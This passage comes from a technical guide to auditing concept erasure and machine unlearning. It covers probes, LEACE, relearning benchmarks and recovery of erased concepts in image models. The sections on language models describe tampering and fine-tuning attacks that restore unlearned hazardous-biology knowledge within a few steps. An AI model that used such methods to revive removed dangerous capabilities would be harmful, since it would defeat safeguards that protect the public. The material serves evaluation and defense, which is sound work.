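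The same problem affects probes at later layers. After an erasure, a probe might predict gender only because the network still represents profession. The auditor can check for this by training and testing the probe on data in which gender and profession are unrelated.

### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures whether an edit is complete, meaning it fully changes the target property, and selective, meaning it leaves other properties alone. The test case is BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. The target property is whether the subject is singular or plural, and the property to leave alone is the number of another noun just before the verb.

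They train probes for both properties on unedited vectors and apply them to edited ones. If an edit removes a property completely, the probe should give all k possible values the same probability. Its completeness is

1 − k/(k − 1) × (total variation distance between the probe's probabilities and equal probabilities)

Selectivity falls as the probe's probabilities for the other property change. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit must do reasonably well on both to score highly. These are the scores at BERT's last layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

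| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (removes the property) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep (reverses the property) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (reverses it using a nonlinear probe) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

With a completeness of 0.33, the probe still gives one of the two values an average probability of about 83%. Stronger settings generally made the edits more complete but less selective. Nonlinear reversals were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two removal methods were the least reliable at nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may encode the relevant information less linearly in its early and middle layers. An auditor would most want to test for recovery in those layers.

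The later layers cannot adapt to the eraser as an attacker can, so it makes sense to train the probes for this test on unedited vectors. But a probe is only a stand-in for those layers, and it may give arbitrary answers for vectors unlike those it was trained on. Canby and colleagues, who did not test LEACE, think this may explain the low scores for removal, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural.

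### Changing the concept instead of deleting it

Reversing a concept avoids that problem, because a plural subject is an ordinary input, but it also tests something different from removing the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that removing information tests whether the network's behaviour depends on it. Activation patching, which copies part of a vector from one input to another, tests whether that part is enough to produce the behaviour.

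*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to deal with correlated features. In its example, a language model uses "walk" 30% of the time, only in the plural, and "goes" 70% of the time, only in the singular. Knowing which verb comes next therefore reveals the full 0.88 bits of information about grammatical number. To remove all information about number, an eraser would also have to remove the choice of verb.

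They instead split each vector into a concept part and a remainder, then recombine parts from different contexts so that the two are statistically independent. They then use the model's own next-word probabilities, rather than a probe, to measure what each part reveals about the concept. Ideally, the concept part contains all the information about the concept and only that, and the remainder contains only the rest.

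LEACE met these criteria only partly. Across several concepts in GPT-2 and Llama 2, it removed 64% of the concept information on average. The concept part alone retained 50% of that information, and the remainder kept 83% of the other information. For singular and plural verbs, the remainder kept essentially all of the other information, and replacing the concept part made the models choose the requested form almost as accurately as they had originally chosen the correct one. The same intervention failed for French grammatical gender.

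These experiments edited the last vector before word prediction, so they do not test whether later layers recover the concept. However, they show that an edit can control a concept without isolating it perfectly.

### Choosing between a probe and a behavioural test

A probe is enough for claims about what a layer contains, but claims about what the network uses need evidence from its behaviour.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
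|---|---|
| A later layer contains the concept in linear form | A probe that succeeds there on new data in which the task and the concept are unrelated |
| The network's output depends on the concept | A change in behaviour that exceeds the random control and that damage or correlated features cannot explain |
| The network does not use the concept | Little change in behaviour after an erasure that later layers have not undone, supported by a test that changes the concept in the input |

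Elazar and colleagues found that a probe on BERT's representations of visible words identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Erasing this information from the last layer did not harm word prediction. BERT may still have used it in earlier layers, so the result applies only to the step from the last layer to the prediction.

Conversely, later layers can fail to recover a concept that a new probe can still find. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) examines filters that shrink some directions without deleting them. A new linear probe can compensate with larger weights, and in the experiments its accuracy was the same with and without the filter. A fixed layer cannot adjust its weights, so if a filter shrank the four clusters to a tenth of their size, x₁ + x₂ would never exceed 0.2, and both ReLU units at the start of this section would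 output zero for everyone. The network would lose Z at that layer, although an attacker could still recover it from the vectors.

The hospital needs a behavioural test of whether its encoder and pneumothorax classifier rely on chest tubes. It might erase tube status and check whether the classifier's scores fall mainly for pneumothorax patients who have a tube. With LEACE, that pattern would not be conclusive, because LEACE could also lower those patients' scores in a classifier that ignored tubes, as in the example of 100 people. TC-LEACE avoids this problem in that example. The hospital could also edit the tube out of the X-rays and run the unmodified network on them, provided the edited images still look like ordinary X-rays.

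## Testing someone who can fine-tune the model

Once the hospital has released its encoder, recipients can fine-tune it, which means continuing to train it on new data. They can also delete an eraser that runs as a separate step, so the auditor needs to test only erasure that the developer has written into the weights. The auditor also needs to measure how much fine-tuning it takes to restore the concept.

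A developer can easily build a linear eraser into the model's weights. If the eraser maps x to Ax + c and the next layer computes Mx + b, the developer can replace that layer with one that computes MAx + Mc + b. The outputs stay the same, and no separate erasure step remains. But the earlier layers still compute the concept, and a small change to the new layer may let it through again.

Suppose a network computes s = x₁ + vx₂ from the four clusters and outputs |s|. With v = 1, the output is 2 for Z = 1 and 0 for Z = 0. Erasing the second coordinate amounts to setting v to 0. The output is then 1 for everyone, and an attacker who sees only the erased vectors learns nothing about Z. A fine-tuner who can adjust v needs only one labelled example to recover Z. For a person at (1, 1), whose output should be 2, the squared error is (|1 + v| − 2)², and its slope at v = 0 is −2. One training step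 of size 0.5 returns v to 1, which makes the network correct on all four clusters, including the three the fine-tuner never used.

This quick recovery doesn't prove that the erasure left the concept behind. A network that had only ever learned to output the size of x₁ could have the same weights, and it would learn Z in the same single step. The auditor has to measure how fast such a network learns Z before treating a quick recovery as evidence that the concept survived.

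### Erasure in models that generate text and images

For generative models, "concept erasure" usually means stopping the model from producing something, such as pictures in a particular painter's style. A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. *Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) states the usual goal as zero probability of producing an image of the concept for every prompt on a chosen list. This condition doesn't cover other prompts or changes to the model's weights. Similar work on language models is called unlearning and mostly targets facts.

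A probe on a model's internal vectors does not measure either kind of erasure. It might detect "church" in an image model that never draws one, and it can miss a concept that the weights still encode. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that disturbs those vectors on the target topic. Probes on the disturbed vectors have low accuracy, yet carefully worded prompts still extract the facts.

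### Recovery against budget

The auditor sets several limits on training data and computation, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the erased model within each, and plots how much of the concept returns. The auditor also gives the same training to a model that never learned the concept. These invented scores are for a four-option multiple-choice quiz on which the original model got 72%.

| Training examples | Erased model | Model that never learned the facts |
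|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 25% |
| 100 | 68% | 27% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 72% | 71% |

Without fine-tuning, the erasure looks perfect. With a million examples, the erased model answers almost everything correctly again, but so does the other model, so we can't use that result to judge the erasure. The useful comparison is at 100 examples, where the erased model gains 42 points and the other model gains 2.

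An experiment with image classifiers shows how much the comparison matters. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) applied ten unlearning methods to a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They removed one class at a time, then updated only the network's last layer, using synthetic vectors instead of photographs. For comparison, they retrained the network from scratch without the removed class. On average across the ten classes, the original network recognised 94.7% of the photographs in the class to be removed.

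| How the class was removed | Accuracy on the class | After updating the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the class | 0.0% | 32.7% |
| SCRUB | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Negative Gradient+ | 0.0% | 23.1% |
| DELETE | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| Bad Teacher | 1.1% | 96.2% |

The retrained network had never seen the class, but it could identify a third of the photographs using features learned from the other nine classes. SCRUB's 33.2% is about the same, so there is little sign on average that SCRUB left any knowledge of the class in the model. Without the retrained network for comparison, that score would look like a failed erasure. DELETE scores more than 60 points above the retrained network.

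An update could also raise accuracy on the removed class by assigning more photographs of every kind to it. Dehghani and colleagues therefore take the harmonic mean of the gain on the removed class and the accuracy kept on the others, then subtract the retrained network's score. By my calculation from the averages, DELETE scores about 0.96 and the retrained network about 0.49 before the subtraction.

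Some unlearned language models stay close to the never-learned baseline, at least after a small amount of fine-tuning. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), each model unlearned a tenth of a dataset and then trained on a random tenth of what it had unlearned. The test measured the shortest prefix of an answer from which the model could regenerate the rest. The baseline, a model trained only on the retained data, did badly throughout. Performance stayed close to that baseline after unlearning with the NPO objective and the paper's own update rule, while it rebounded sharply after RMU with a conventional update rule.

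An erased model's general ability and starting score can both distort the comparison. A model badly damaged by erasure may resist fine-tuning because it can no longer do much, and *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) does not count such a model as robust. The audit should therefore report general ability alongside recovery. Starting scores matter because if one model rises from 25% to 60% and another from 45% to 60%, the second gains less but ends with the same knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares versions that had nearly the same accuracy before retraining.

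### Telling recovered facts from newly taught ones

If the auditor trains a model on the erased facts and then asks about those facts, correct answers may only show that the model learned the facts from that training. Deeb and Roger avoid this by training on some of the erased facts and testing on others that nobody could work out from the first group.

Their definition of removal starts from a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after the original training and U the unlearning procedure. U has removed the fact if

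I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the final weights would look no different if the answer had been 1949. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger test for it indirectly. An unlearning method that merely makes a model withhold a group of facts has probably hidden them all in a similar way. Training on part of the group may then undo the hiding for the rest.

Deeb and Roger applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. They tested three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, one of which was the years of major events in the 20th century. The attacker fine-tuned the unlearned model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. Deeb and Roger divided its accuracy on those 157 by the accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning. This recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods and all three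 sets, with unlearning settings that did little damage to the model's other knowledge. Fine-tuning still recovered the years when stronger RMU settings reduced accuracy on other knowledge to 25%.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates the attacker's success, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 62%, the rate would be 89%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only 82% of the accuracy above chance. The correction is too small to change the conclusion.

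As a control, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never learned these birthdays was trained on some of them and then scored at most 31.2% on questions about the rest. This was the best result from several settings, which could account for much of the excess over the 25% expected from guessing. Training on some birthdays therefore teaches a model almost nothing about the others.

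The invented birthdays also gave the most favourable results for unlearning. When Deeb and Roger taught the model the birthdays and then made it unlearn them, the recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, close to what guessing would produce. They suspect that facts added by fine-tuning are stored more superficially in the weights and are easier to remove. With invented facts, an auditor can easily be sure that the test facts are independent and find a model that never learned them, but an erasure that passes with invented facts may fail with facts from the original training.

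The result also depends on which facts the auditor trains the model on. According to *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), forgotten answers returned after training on text in the same format about different people or things, but not after training on text about the same people or things in a different format. An auditor who trains on facts formatted differently from the test questions could therefore pass an erasure that other training facts would have undone.

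Deeb and Roger tried to defeat their own test with a model that hid certain birthdays but still answered questions about others. The model got 35% of the hidden birthdays right and 82% of the others. After training on some of the hidden birthdays, it got 83% of the remaining hidden ones right. The test also recovered knowledge from a model built to resist fine-tuning, after a wider search over training settings. It could still miss facts if an unlearning method hid each one in a separate part of the network. It also needs facts that are independent of one another, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest.

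### Evidence from language models

The early evidence on removed concepts lacked these controls. In 2024, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* reported tests on DistilBERT, a small model that had been trained to mark names in text. Its F1 score, which combines missed names and false alarms, was 0.937. Deleting the half of its neurons most associated with place names lowered the score to 0.034, and retraining for two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915. But the retraining used the task's own data, which could have retaught the concept. In a second small model, deleting the same number of neurons at random halved the score, and retraining fully restored it. The experiment shows that a damaged network can relearn its task, but not how much of the concept had survived the deletion.

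Attacks that use much less fine-tuning give stronger evidence. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make a Llama 3 model unlearn biology that could help someone do harm. They then attacked the resulting models with prompts and with tampering, which means changing a model's weights or internal vectors. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. The table gives accuracy on a four-option biology quiz and a score for conversation quality, where higher is better.

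| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

An auditor who tried only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, resisted it only in a model that could barely hold a conversation. Che and colleagues had no comparison model that had never learned the material, and some of their training text was about biology, so new learning could explain part of the rise in scores after fine-tuning. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because a single training step, which is very little time to learn a field, raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods.

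Fine-tuning was also a useful test for cases where the attacker will never have the weights. On 64 of the 65 models tested, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks. It also matched or beat attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept private on 60 of the 65. A developer who offers a model only through a website could therefore use a fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might extract.

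The missing baseline exists for a similar model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered documents related to hazardous biology out of the training data, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this substantially, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

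The contrast was just as clear with harmless data. Fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid representation rerouting. That method is closely related to linear erasure because it aims to scramble a model's vectors on the target topic until they contain no linear information about it. Its failure is good evidence that disturbing the vectors leaves most of the knowledge in the weights.

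The filtered models are an imperfect baseline. The stricter filter removed over 8% of all documents, including harmless ones that shared vocabulary with the target, so those models may have learned slowly partly because they lacked related background. Scores can also rise without any new knowledge. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the original quiz, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

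O'Brien and colleagues also doubt that filtering training data works for tendencies, such as writing toxic text. Models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxicity did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small share of the documents, whereas a tendency needs no precise knowledge. The auditor faces a similar problem with gender in the biographies. Almost any large collection of text contains information about gender, so no one could realistically train a version of BERT that had never learned it.

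*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the unlearning methods it tested, including its own, withstood fine-tuning. Its own method held up best against fine-tuning on general text but failed against fine-tuning on related documents. Repeating the erasure after fine-tuning lowered the biology score again, even in models trained directly on the removed material. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers and keeps the weights can repeat the erasure every time, but a company that has published the weights cannot, so an audit should treat the two cases as different threats.

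### Evidence from image models

Liu and Zhang fine-tuned versions of the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion from which two widely used methods, ESD and UCE, had erased ten kinds of object. ESD retrains part of the model to steer away from the concept, and UCE edits weights with a formula. One attack reversed ESD's training objective, and the other used DreamBooth, which teaches a model a new subject from a few pictures. The figures show how often a separate classifier recognised the object in the generated images.

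| Erasure | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

In a timing test on one object, every recovery took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the concepts were dormant. However, they had no comparison with a model that had never learned the objects, and DreamBooth is designed to teach models new concepts. Some of its results look more like teaching than recovery. After UCE, DreamBooth raised the score for chain saws to 98.5%, above the original model's 77.3%, and lowered the score for golf balls from 68.5% to 15%.

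The reversed training is more convincing, at least for ESD. It brought most objects back to about their original level, whether that level was high or low. French horns returned to 100% (originally 99.8%) and cassette players to 9.8% (originally 6.8%). It is not obvious why teaching the objects afresh would reproduce the original model's weakness with cassette players.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) explains such results by distinguishing avoidance, in which the model steers away from a concept it can still draw, from destruction, which makes the concept itself unlikely. Its tests on seven methods and 13 concepts leave the weights unchanged, so they don't measure what fine-tuning can do. A search for inputs that trigger the concept succeeded 71.2% of the time after UCE but only 0.6% after gradient ascent, which trains the model directly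 to make the concept less likely. Gradient ascent also damaged unrelated concepts much more, with 52.2% accuracy on them compared with 75.0% for UCE. Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. If they are right, reviving a concept should take less fine-tuning after UCE than after gradient ascent. An auditor could check this by plotting how much of the concept returns after each method against the amount of fine-tuning.

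Someone who fine-tunes a released model for a harmless purpose may undo a concept's erasure without noticing. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, found that fine-tuning two versions of Stable Diffusion on seemingly unrelated images could bring erased concepts back. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) uses the term "erasure persistence" for suppression that survives later fine-tuning, and notes that it has received little attention in existing methods.

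### How large a budget is informative

Anyone can teach any model anything with enough data, so developers can rightly object to treating eventual recovery as a failure of erasure. But that doesn't explain why an erased model should recover in 16 steps knowledge that is hard to teach a model that lacks it, even over thousands of steps.

If the audit asks whether the concept is still in the weights, the best budget is the largest one at which the never-learned model still scores near its starting point. A smaller budget might not uncover what remains, and a larger one teaches the model the answer. The held-out-facts design allows more training than a test on the same facts, because the training facts don't contain the answers. If a small budget is enough to bring the concept back, that is strong evidence that it was still in the weights, provided the never-learned model doesn't improve as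 well. Passing on a small budget is weak evidence of removal, since the next hundred examples might undo the erasure.

If the audit is meant to determine whether a release is safe, the test budget has to match the adversary's. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their runs took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. They expect good data to be harder to get, because the biology quiz and its companion datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. The auditor should therefore vary the number of steps and the amount and quality of the data. If the model that never learned the concept also becomes dangerous within the adversary's budget, even perfect removal would not make the release safe, and the developer would have to keep the weights private or rely on other safeguards.

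The hospital cannot use held-out facts to test its encoder, because recognising a chest tube is a skill, and training on some patients' X-rays helps with everyone else's. It can train a second encoder without any images that show a tube, but in the Dunedin X-rays that would also remove 39% of the pneumothorax images. A third encoder, trained with the same number of pneumothorax images removed at random, would show how much of any difference comes from having less data.

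The hospital could then fine-tune all three encoders and the erased one on a partner site's images to detect pneumothorax, and check at each budget how much the diagnosis depends on tubes. If most of the site's pneumothorax patients have tubes, even the encoder trained without images of tubes may learn to rely on them. The partner would then need to change its training data, because no erasure at the hospital could prevent this.

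## Why published verdicts disagree and how to compare them

An auditor who cannot run all of these tests has to rely partly on published results, which often seem to conflict. One team reports that an eraser works, while another recovers the concept from what looks like the same eraser's output. Many of these conflicts disappear once the reader knows which adversary each team used.

### Reading two papers side by side

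Before deciding which paper to believe, the auditor should look up the same five things in both.

1. What kind of classifier tried to predict the concept, whether the team trained it before or after erasure, and what it received besides the vector.
2. How many labelled examples it had, how many settings the team tried, and whether the published figure is an average, the best run or the worst.
3. Which network produced the vectors, and at which layer.
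4. What accuracy guessing would achieve, and what the same classifier achieved before erasure.
5. What result the team would have counted as a failure.

Papers often omit information needed to compare their verdicts. In *Robust Concept Erasure via Kernelized Rate-Distortion Maximization*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Monath and colleagues (2023) used their eraser, KRaM, to remove information about makeup from images of celebrities' faces. A classifier's accuracy at detecting makeup fell from 85.7% to 69.6%, which they present as evidence that KRaM removes the concept. They do not report the accuracy of always guessing the more common label, so readers cannot tell whether 69.6% is a small leak or a large one.

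When the baselines are known, a simple ratio puts results from different datasets on one scale:

remaining share = (accuracy after erasure − guessing) / (accuracy before erasure − guessing)

The auditor can then ask whether a single set of vectors could have produced both results. It could have if a strong attacker succeeded where a weak one failed, as happened with the small network and the logistic probe on the four clusters. If a weak attacker succeeded where a stronger one failed, and the stronger one could have used the same rule, either the stronger one was badly trained or the vectors were different. If the attackers were the same, the results must differ for another reason, such as the encoder, the tuning or chance.

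### Censored faces

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, trained encoders against an adversary, a network trained to infer a sensitive attribute, and reported that this censoring worked. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, found much more leakage. They point out that Xie and colleagues tested the encoders with logistic regression, which is weaker than the adversary used in training. Song and Shmatikov instead attacked with a new network of the same design as that adversary.

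One dataset was UTKFace, a set of about 23,000 face images. The encoder's task was to predict gender, and the attribute to hide was race. The attacker had about 9,000 images labelled by race and could run them through the encoder.

| Attack on UTKFace | Accuracy for race | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority guess | 42.5% | 0% |
| New network, no censoring | 62.2% | 100% |
| New network, after adversarial censoring | 53.3% | 55% |
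| The same, with "de-censoring" | 59.4% | 86% |

De-censoring has three steps. The attacker first trains a network to predict race from the images. They then train a second network to convert each censored vector into the features that the first network computes from the same image. Finally, they train a classifier to predict race from the converted vectors.

This attack needs no more images, labels or access than the direct one. The conversion uses only the censored vector, so it cannot add information about race. The information behind the extra 6 points was already in that vector, but the direct attack did not recover it. Testing with an attacker as strong as the training adversary therefore still underestimated the leak.

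The two teams' verdicts are compatible, but Song and Shmatikov's explanation for the difference is an inference, because they did not report a logistic regression on their own censored vectors. The explanation is plausible because they used the same censoring strength as Xie and colleagues and, for a set of health records, a similar encoder. On those records, censoring only reduced the attack's accuracy at predicting a patient's age group from 32.5% to 32.0%, compared with 16.0% for guessing. Training a logistic regression on the same vectors would show whether the explanation is correct.

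One of Song and Shmatikov's results does not support a conclusion as strong as theirs, that censoring cannot suppress this kind of information. They trained an encoder to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones while hiding which of 365 types of scene a photograph showed. A different censoring method, which limits how much information the vector carries, lowered the attacker's accuracy from 31.0% to 2.3%, when guessing would score 1.4%. De-censoring raised it only to 3.1%, and the encoder lost less than 2 points on its own task. Applying different thresholds to the same evidence, a strict reader would say that the vectors still leak, while an auditor who allows a gain of 2 points over guessing would pass them.

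The choice of layer also affects the verdict. In another experiment, Song and Shmatikov censored a gender classifier to hide people's identities, then reused parts of it to build a model that recognises individuals. When they censored only the last layer, reusing an earlier layer's features gave up to 7.4 points more accuracy than training from scratch. When they censored the first layer instead, reusing any layer gave almost no benefit and usually lowered accuracy. A good result at the last layer may be enough if recipients get only that layer's vectors, but it does not rule out recovery by someone who has the model.

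### When probes and indicator tasks disagree

Some researchers test for a concept directly in the vectors, without training a classifier, usually by measuring which vectors are similar. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) call these tests "indicator tasks". They found that probes and indicator tasks can lead to opposite conclusions about the same eraser.

Their first experiment used RLACE to erase gender bias from BERT's vectors for words in context. They left out explicitly gendered words such as "queen" and labelled the 10,000 vectors at each end of a gender direction as masculine or feminine. They then compared a linear probe with two indicator tasks. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) tests whether one group of words is closer than another to words about careers rather than family. The neighbour test checks whether words with a strong gender bias have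 similarly biased words among their 100 nearest neighbours.

| Test | Before erasure | After RLACE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, accuracy | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| WEAT, effect size | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Neighbour test, correlation | 0.638 | 0.601 |

Levy and colleagues explain that the indicators detected nonlinear bias, which makes sense for the neighbour test. On the four clusters, everyone's nearest neighbours are the other people at the same point, who share their value of Z, so the test would detect Z perfectly while a logistic probe would learn nothing.

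The neighbour test may also exaggerate the bias that remains. Each word has a separate vector for every context, so the neighbours of "nurse" in one sentence may be "nurse" in other sentences. These vectors would tend to have the same gender label even if they had only the word in common.

The WEAT result is harder to explain. WEAT uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, so a word's WEAT score is a linear function of its vector once all the vectors are scaled to the same length. If the scores were roughly normal in two equal groups, with an effect size of 1.13, a single cut-off could classify about 75% of the words correctly. A linear probe for the same groups should then have done much better than 48.7%.

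The two tests may disagree because the remaining bias depends on rescaling the vectors, or because the tests used different words. The probe was also a perceptron, a linear classifier that may not find the best rule when no line separates the groups perfectly. The published results do not distinguish these explanations, but training a logistic regression on rescaled vectors of the words used in WEAT would help.

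The second experiment compared two ways of using INLP to erase several grammatical properties, such as tense and number. One version edits the vectors after dealing with each property, and the other edits them only once, at the end. The indicator task presents four words, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped", and uses the similarity of their vectors to pick the odd one out. "Strolling" differs in grammar and "bumped" in meaning. These are the results for English, where "ideal" means random guessing for the probes and, for the indicator task, replacing every word with its dictionary form:

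| Test | No erasure | Edit after each property | Edit once at the end | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, average F1 | 92.8 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Picks the odd one out in grammar | 9.4% | 20.2% | 3.6% | 0.2% |
| Picks the odd one out in meaning | 77.5% | 41.1% | 88.7% | 87.8% |

Probes recover less grammar when the vectors are edited after each property, but a single edit at the end does better on the indicator task, because the vectors then group words by meaning. The pattern was the same in Spanish and Hebrew. Levy and colleagues prefer the single edit.

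Their results do not show that the single edit removes more grammatical information. With random vectors, the task would pick each of the four words 25% of the time. Editing after each property moved both figures towards 25%, so the rise from 9.4% to 20.2% may only mean that the edits damaged the vectors. The task measures whether grammar or meaning has more influence on similarity, so a loss of meaning can make grammar look stronger. The two tests also used different vectors, since the probes used vectors of words in context and the indicator task used one averaged vector per word.

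The better test depends on what the vectors are for. A developer who wants a search tool to treat "walked" and "walking" alike should give more weight to the indicator task. For a privacy audit, the probes matter more, because even a linear attacker can still recover a good deal of grammatical information after the single edit (F1 score of 64.2).

An indicator task is most useful to an auditor when a probe has failed, since it may reveal a leak that the probe missed. It cannot overturn the result of a probe that succeeded. Levy and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of test, and they say it is unclear whether indicator tasks can detect linear separation.

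### One dataset, several verdicts

The biographies are the best dataset for comparing nonlinear erasers, because several teams have tested the same erasers on them. The KRaM paper does not use this dataset, so its figures here come from other teams. In this table, profession accuracy shows how much useful information remains after erasure.

| Eraser | Tested by | Attacker | Majority guess | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
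|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | Saillenfest and Lemberger | One kind of network, average of five runs | 53.5% | 98.6% | 79.8% |
| FaRM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | The same | 53.5% | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | Saillenfest and Lemberger | The same | 53.5% | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | Saillenfest and Lemberger | The same | 53.5% | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| FaRM, KRaM and other earlier erasers | Akbari and colleagues | Best of ten networks and SVMs | 53.7% | About 62% or more | Plotted only |
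| Obliviator | Akbari and colleagues | The same | 53.7% | Close to guessing | Plotted only |
| Obliviator | Simai and colleagues | A network | 53.7% | About 56% | 56%, or 61% with profession labels |
| Conditional autoencoder | Simai and colleagues | A network | 53.7% | 54.7% | 72.3% |

All the vectors come from BERT. Akbari and colleagues froze BERT's weights and used the last-layer vector of the token that opens each text, as did Saillenfest and Lemberger. Both teams also took their data split from the same earlier study. Saillenfest and Lemberger describe it as 399,423 biographies, split 65% for training, 10% for validation and 25% for testing. The encoder and the split are therefore unlikely to explain why the two teams' results differ.

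LEACE is the clearest case of verdicts differing because the adversaries differed. Logistic probes could not predict gender from the erased biography vectors, but Saillenfest and Lemberger's network did so with 98.6% accuracy. On the CelebA photographs, three attackers on the same LEACE vectors likewise had AUROCs from 0.5 to about 0.9.

The choice of adversary may also explain why KRaM looks much better in one paper than in the other. Saillenfest and Lemberger's attacker beat the majority guess by 2.9 points, while Akbari and colleagues' best attacker beat it by at least 8. Saillenfest and Lemberger used a scikit-learn network, apparently at its default size, and stopped training after at most 20 passes through the data. Akbari and colleagues trained ten attackers, three runs of a network with two hidden layers and seven SVMs with different settings, and reported the highest accuracy.

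Choosing the best of ten attackers explains little of the gap, because with about 100,000 people in the test set, chance would raise the best score by only about a quarter of a point.

Some differences between published results don't come from the adversary. Both versions of Obliviator faced the same attacker, so the 5-point difference in their profession accuracy comes from supervision. Simai and colleagues' figure of about 56% for gender is consistent with Akbari and colleagues' claim that Obliviator reaches chance, because Obliviator erases gradually and Simai and colleagues chose an intermediate point for their comparison.

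The encoder can change a verdict too. When Akbari and colleagues replaced BERT's vectors with GPT-2's, FaRM and KRaM reduced profession accuracy almost to the level of guessing. A developer who had read only the BERT results would have expected the GPT-2 vectors to be much more useful after erasure.

Sometimes experiments differ in several ways at once. In another of Akbari and colleagues' experiments, the best earlier eraser left gender predictable at 14 points above chance instead of 8. But there they had fine-tuned BERT to predict profession and let the erasers use profession labels, so we cannot attribute the difference to either change alone.

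Teams also differ in which run they publish. According to their appendix, Akbari and colleagues reported the worst of three runs for each curve, although their main text mentions five. Simai and colleagues reported the best of five runs for their autoencoder. Comparing the two papers' headline results directly would therefore favour the autoencoder. Simai and colleagues' own test of Obliviator is a better basis for comparison.

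Verdicts can disagree simply because test sets are small. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues erased gender from GloVe word vectors and reported an attacker's accuracy of 52.6% after KRaM and 53.9% after FaRM, so KRaM appeared slightly better. Saillenfest and Lemberger repeated the experiment using their own versions of both erasers and found the reverse order, 53.7% for KRaM and 52.7% for FaRM. Their test set had about 4,400 words labelled masculine or feminine, which gives each figure a standard error of about 0.75 points, so neither result is good evidence that one eraser is better.

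Even the choice of score can reverse a ranking. Saillenfest and Lemberger also measured minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit the gender labels using a probe. A higher number means gender is harder to learn from the vectors. By this measure, FaRM did best on the biographies with 237 kilobits, followed by KRaM with 212 and LEOPARD with 194, but accuracy ranked them in the opposite order.

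These lengths are for 100,000 biographies. Without any vectors, transmitting gender takes about one bit per person, or 100 kilobits in total. All three results are well above that, so the probes must have made confident predictions that were often wrong. The ranking may therefore reflect how badly the probes overfitted more than how much gender information the vectors contained.

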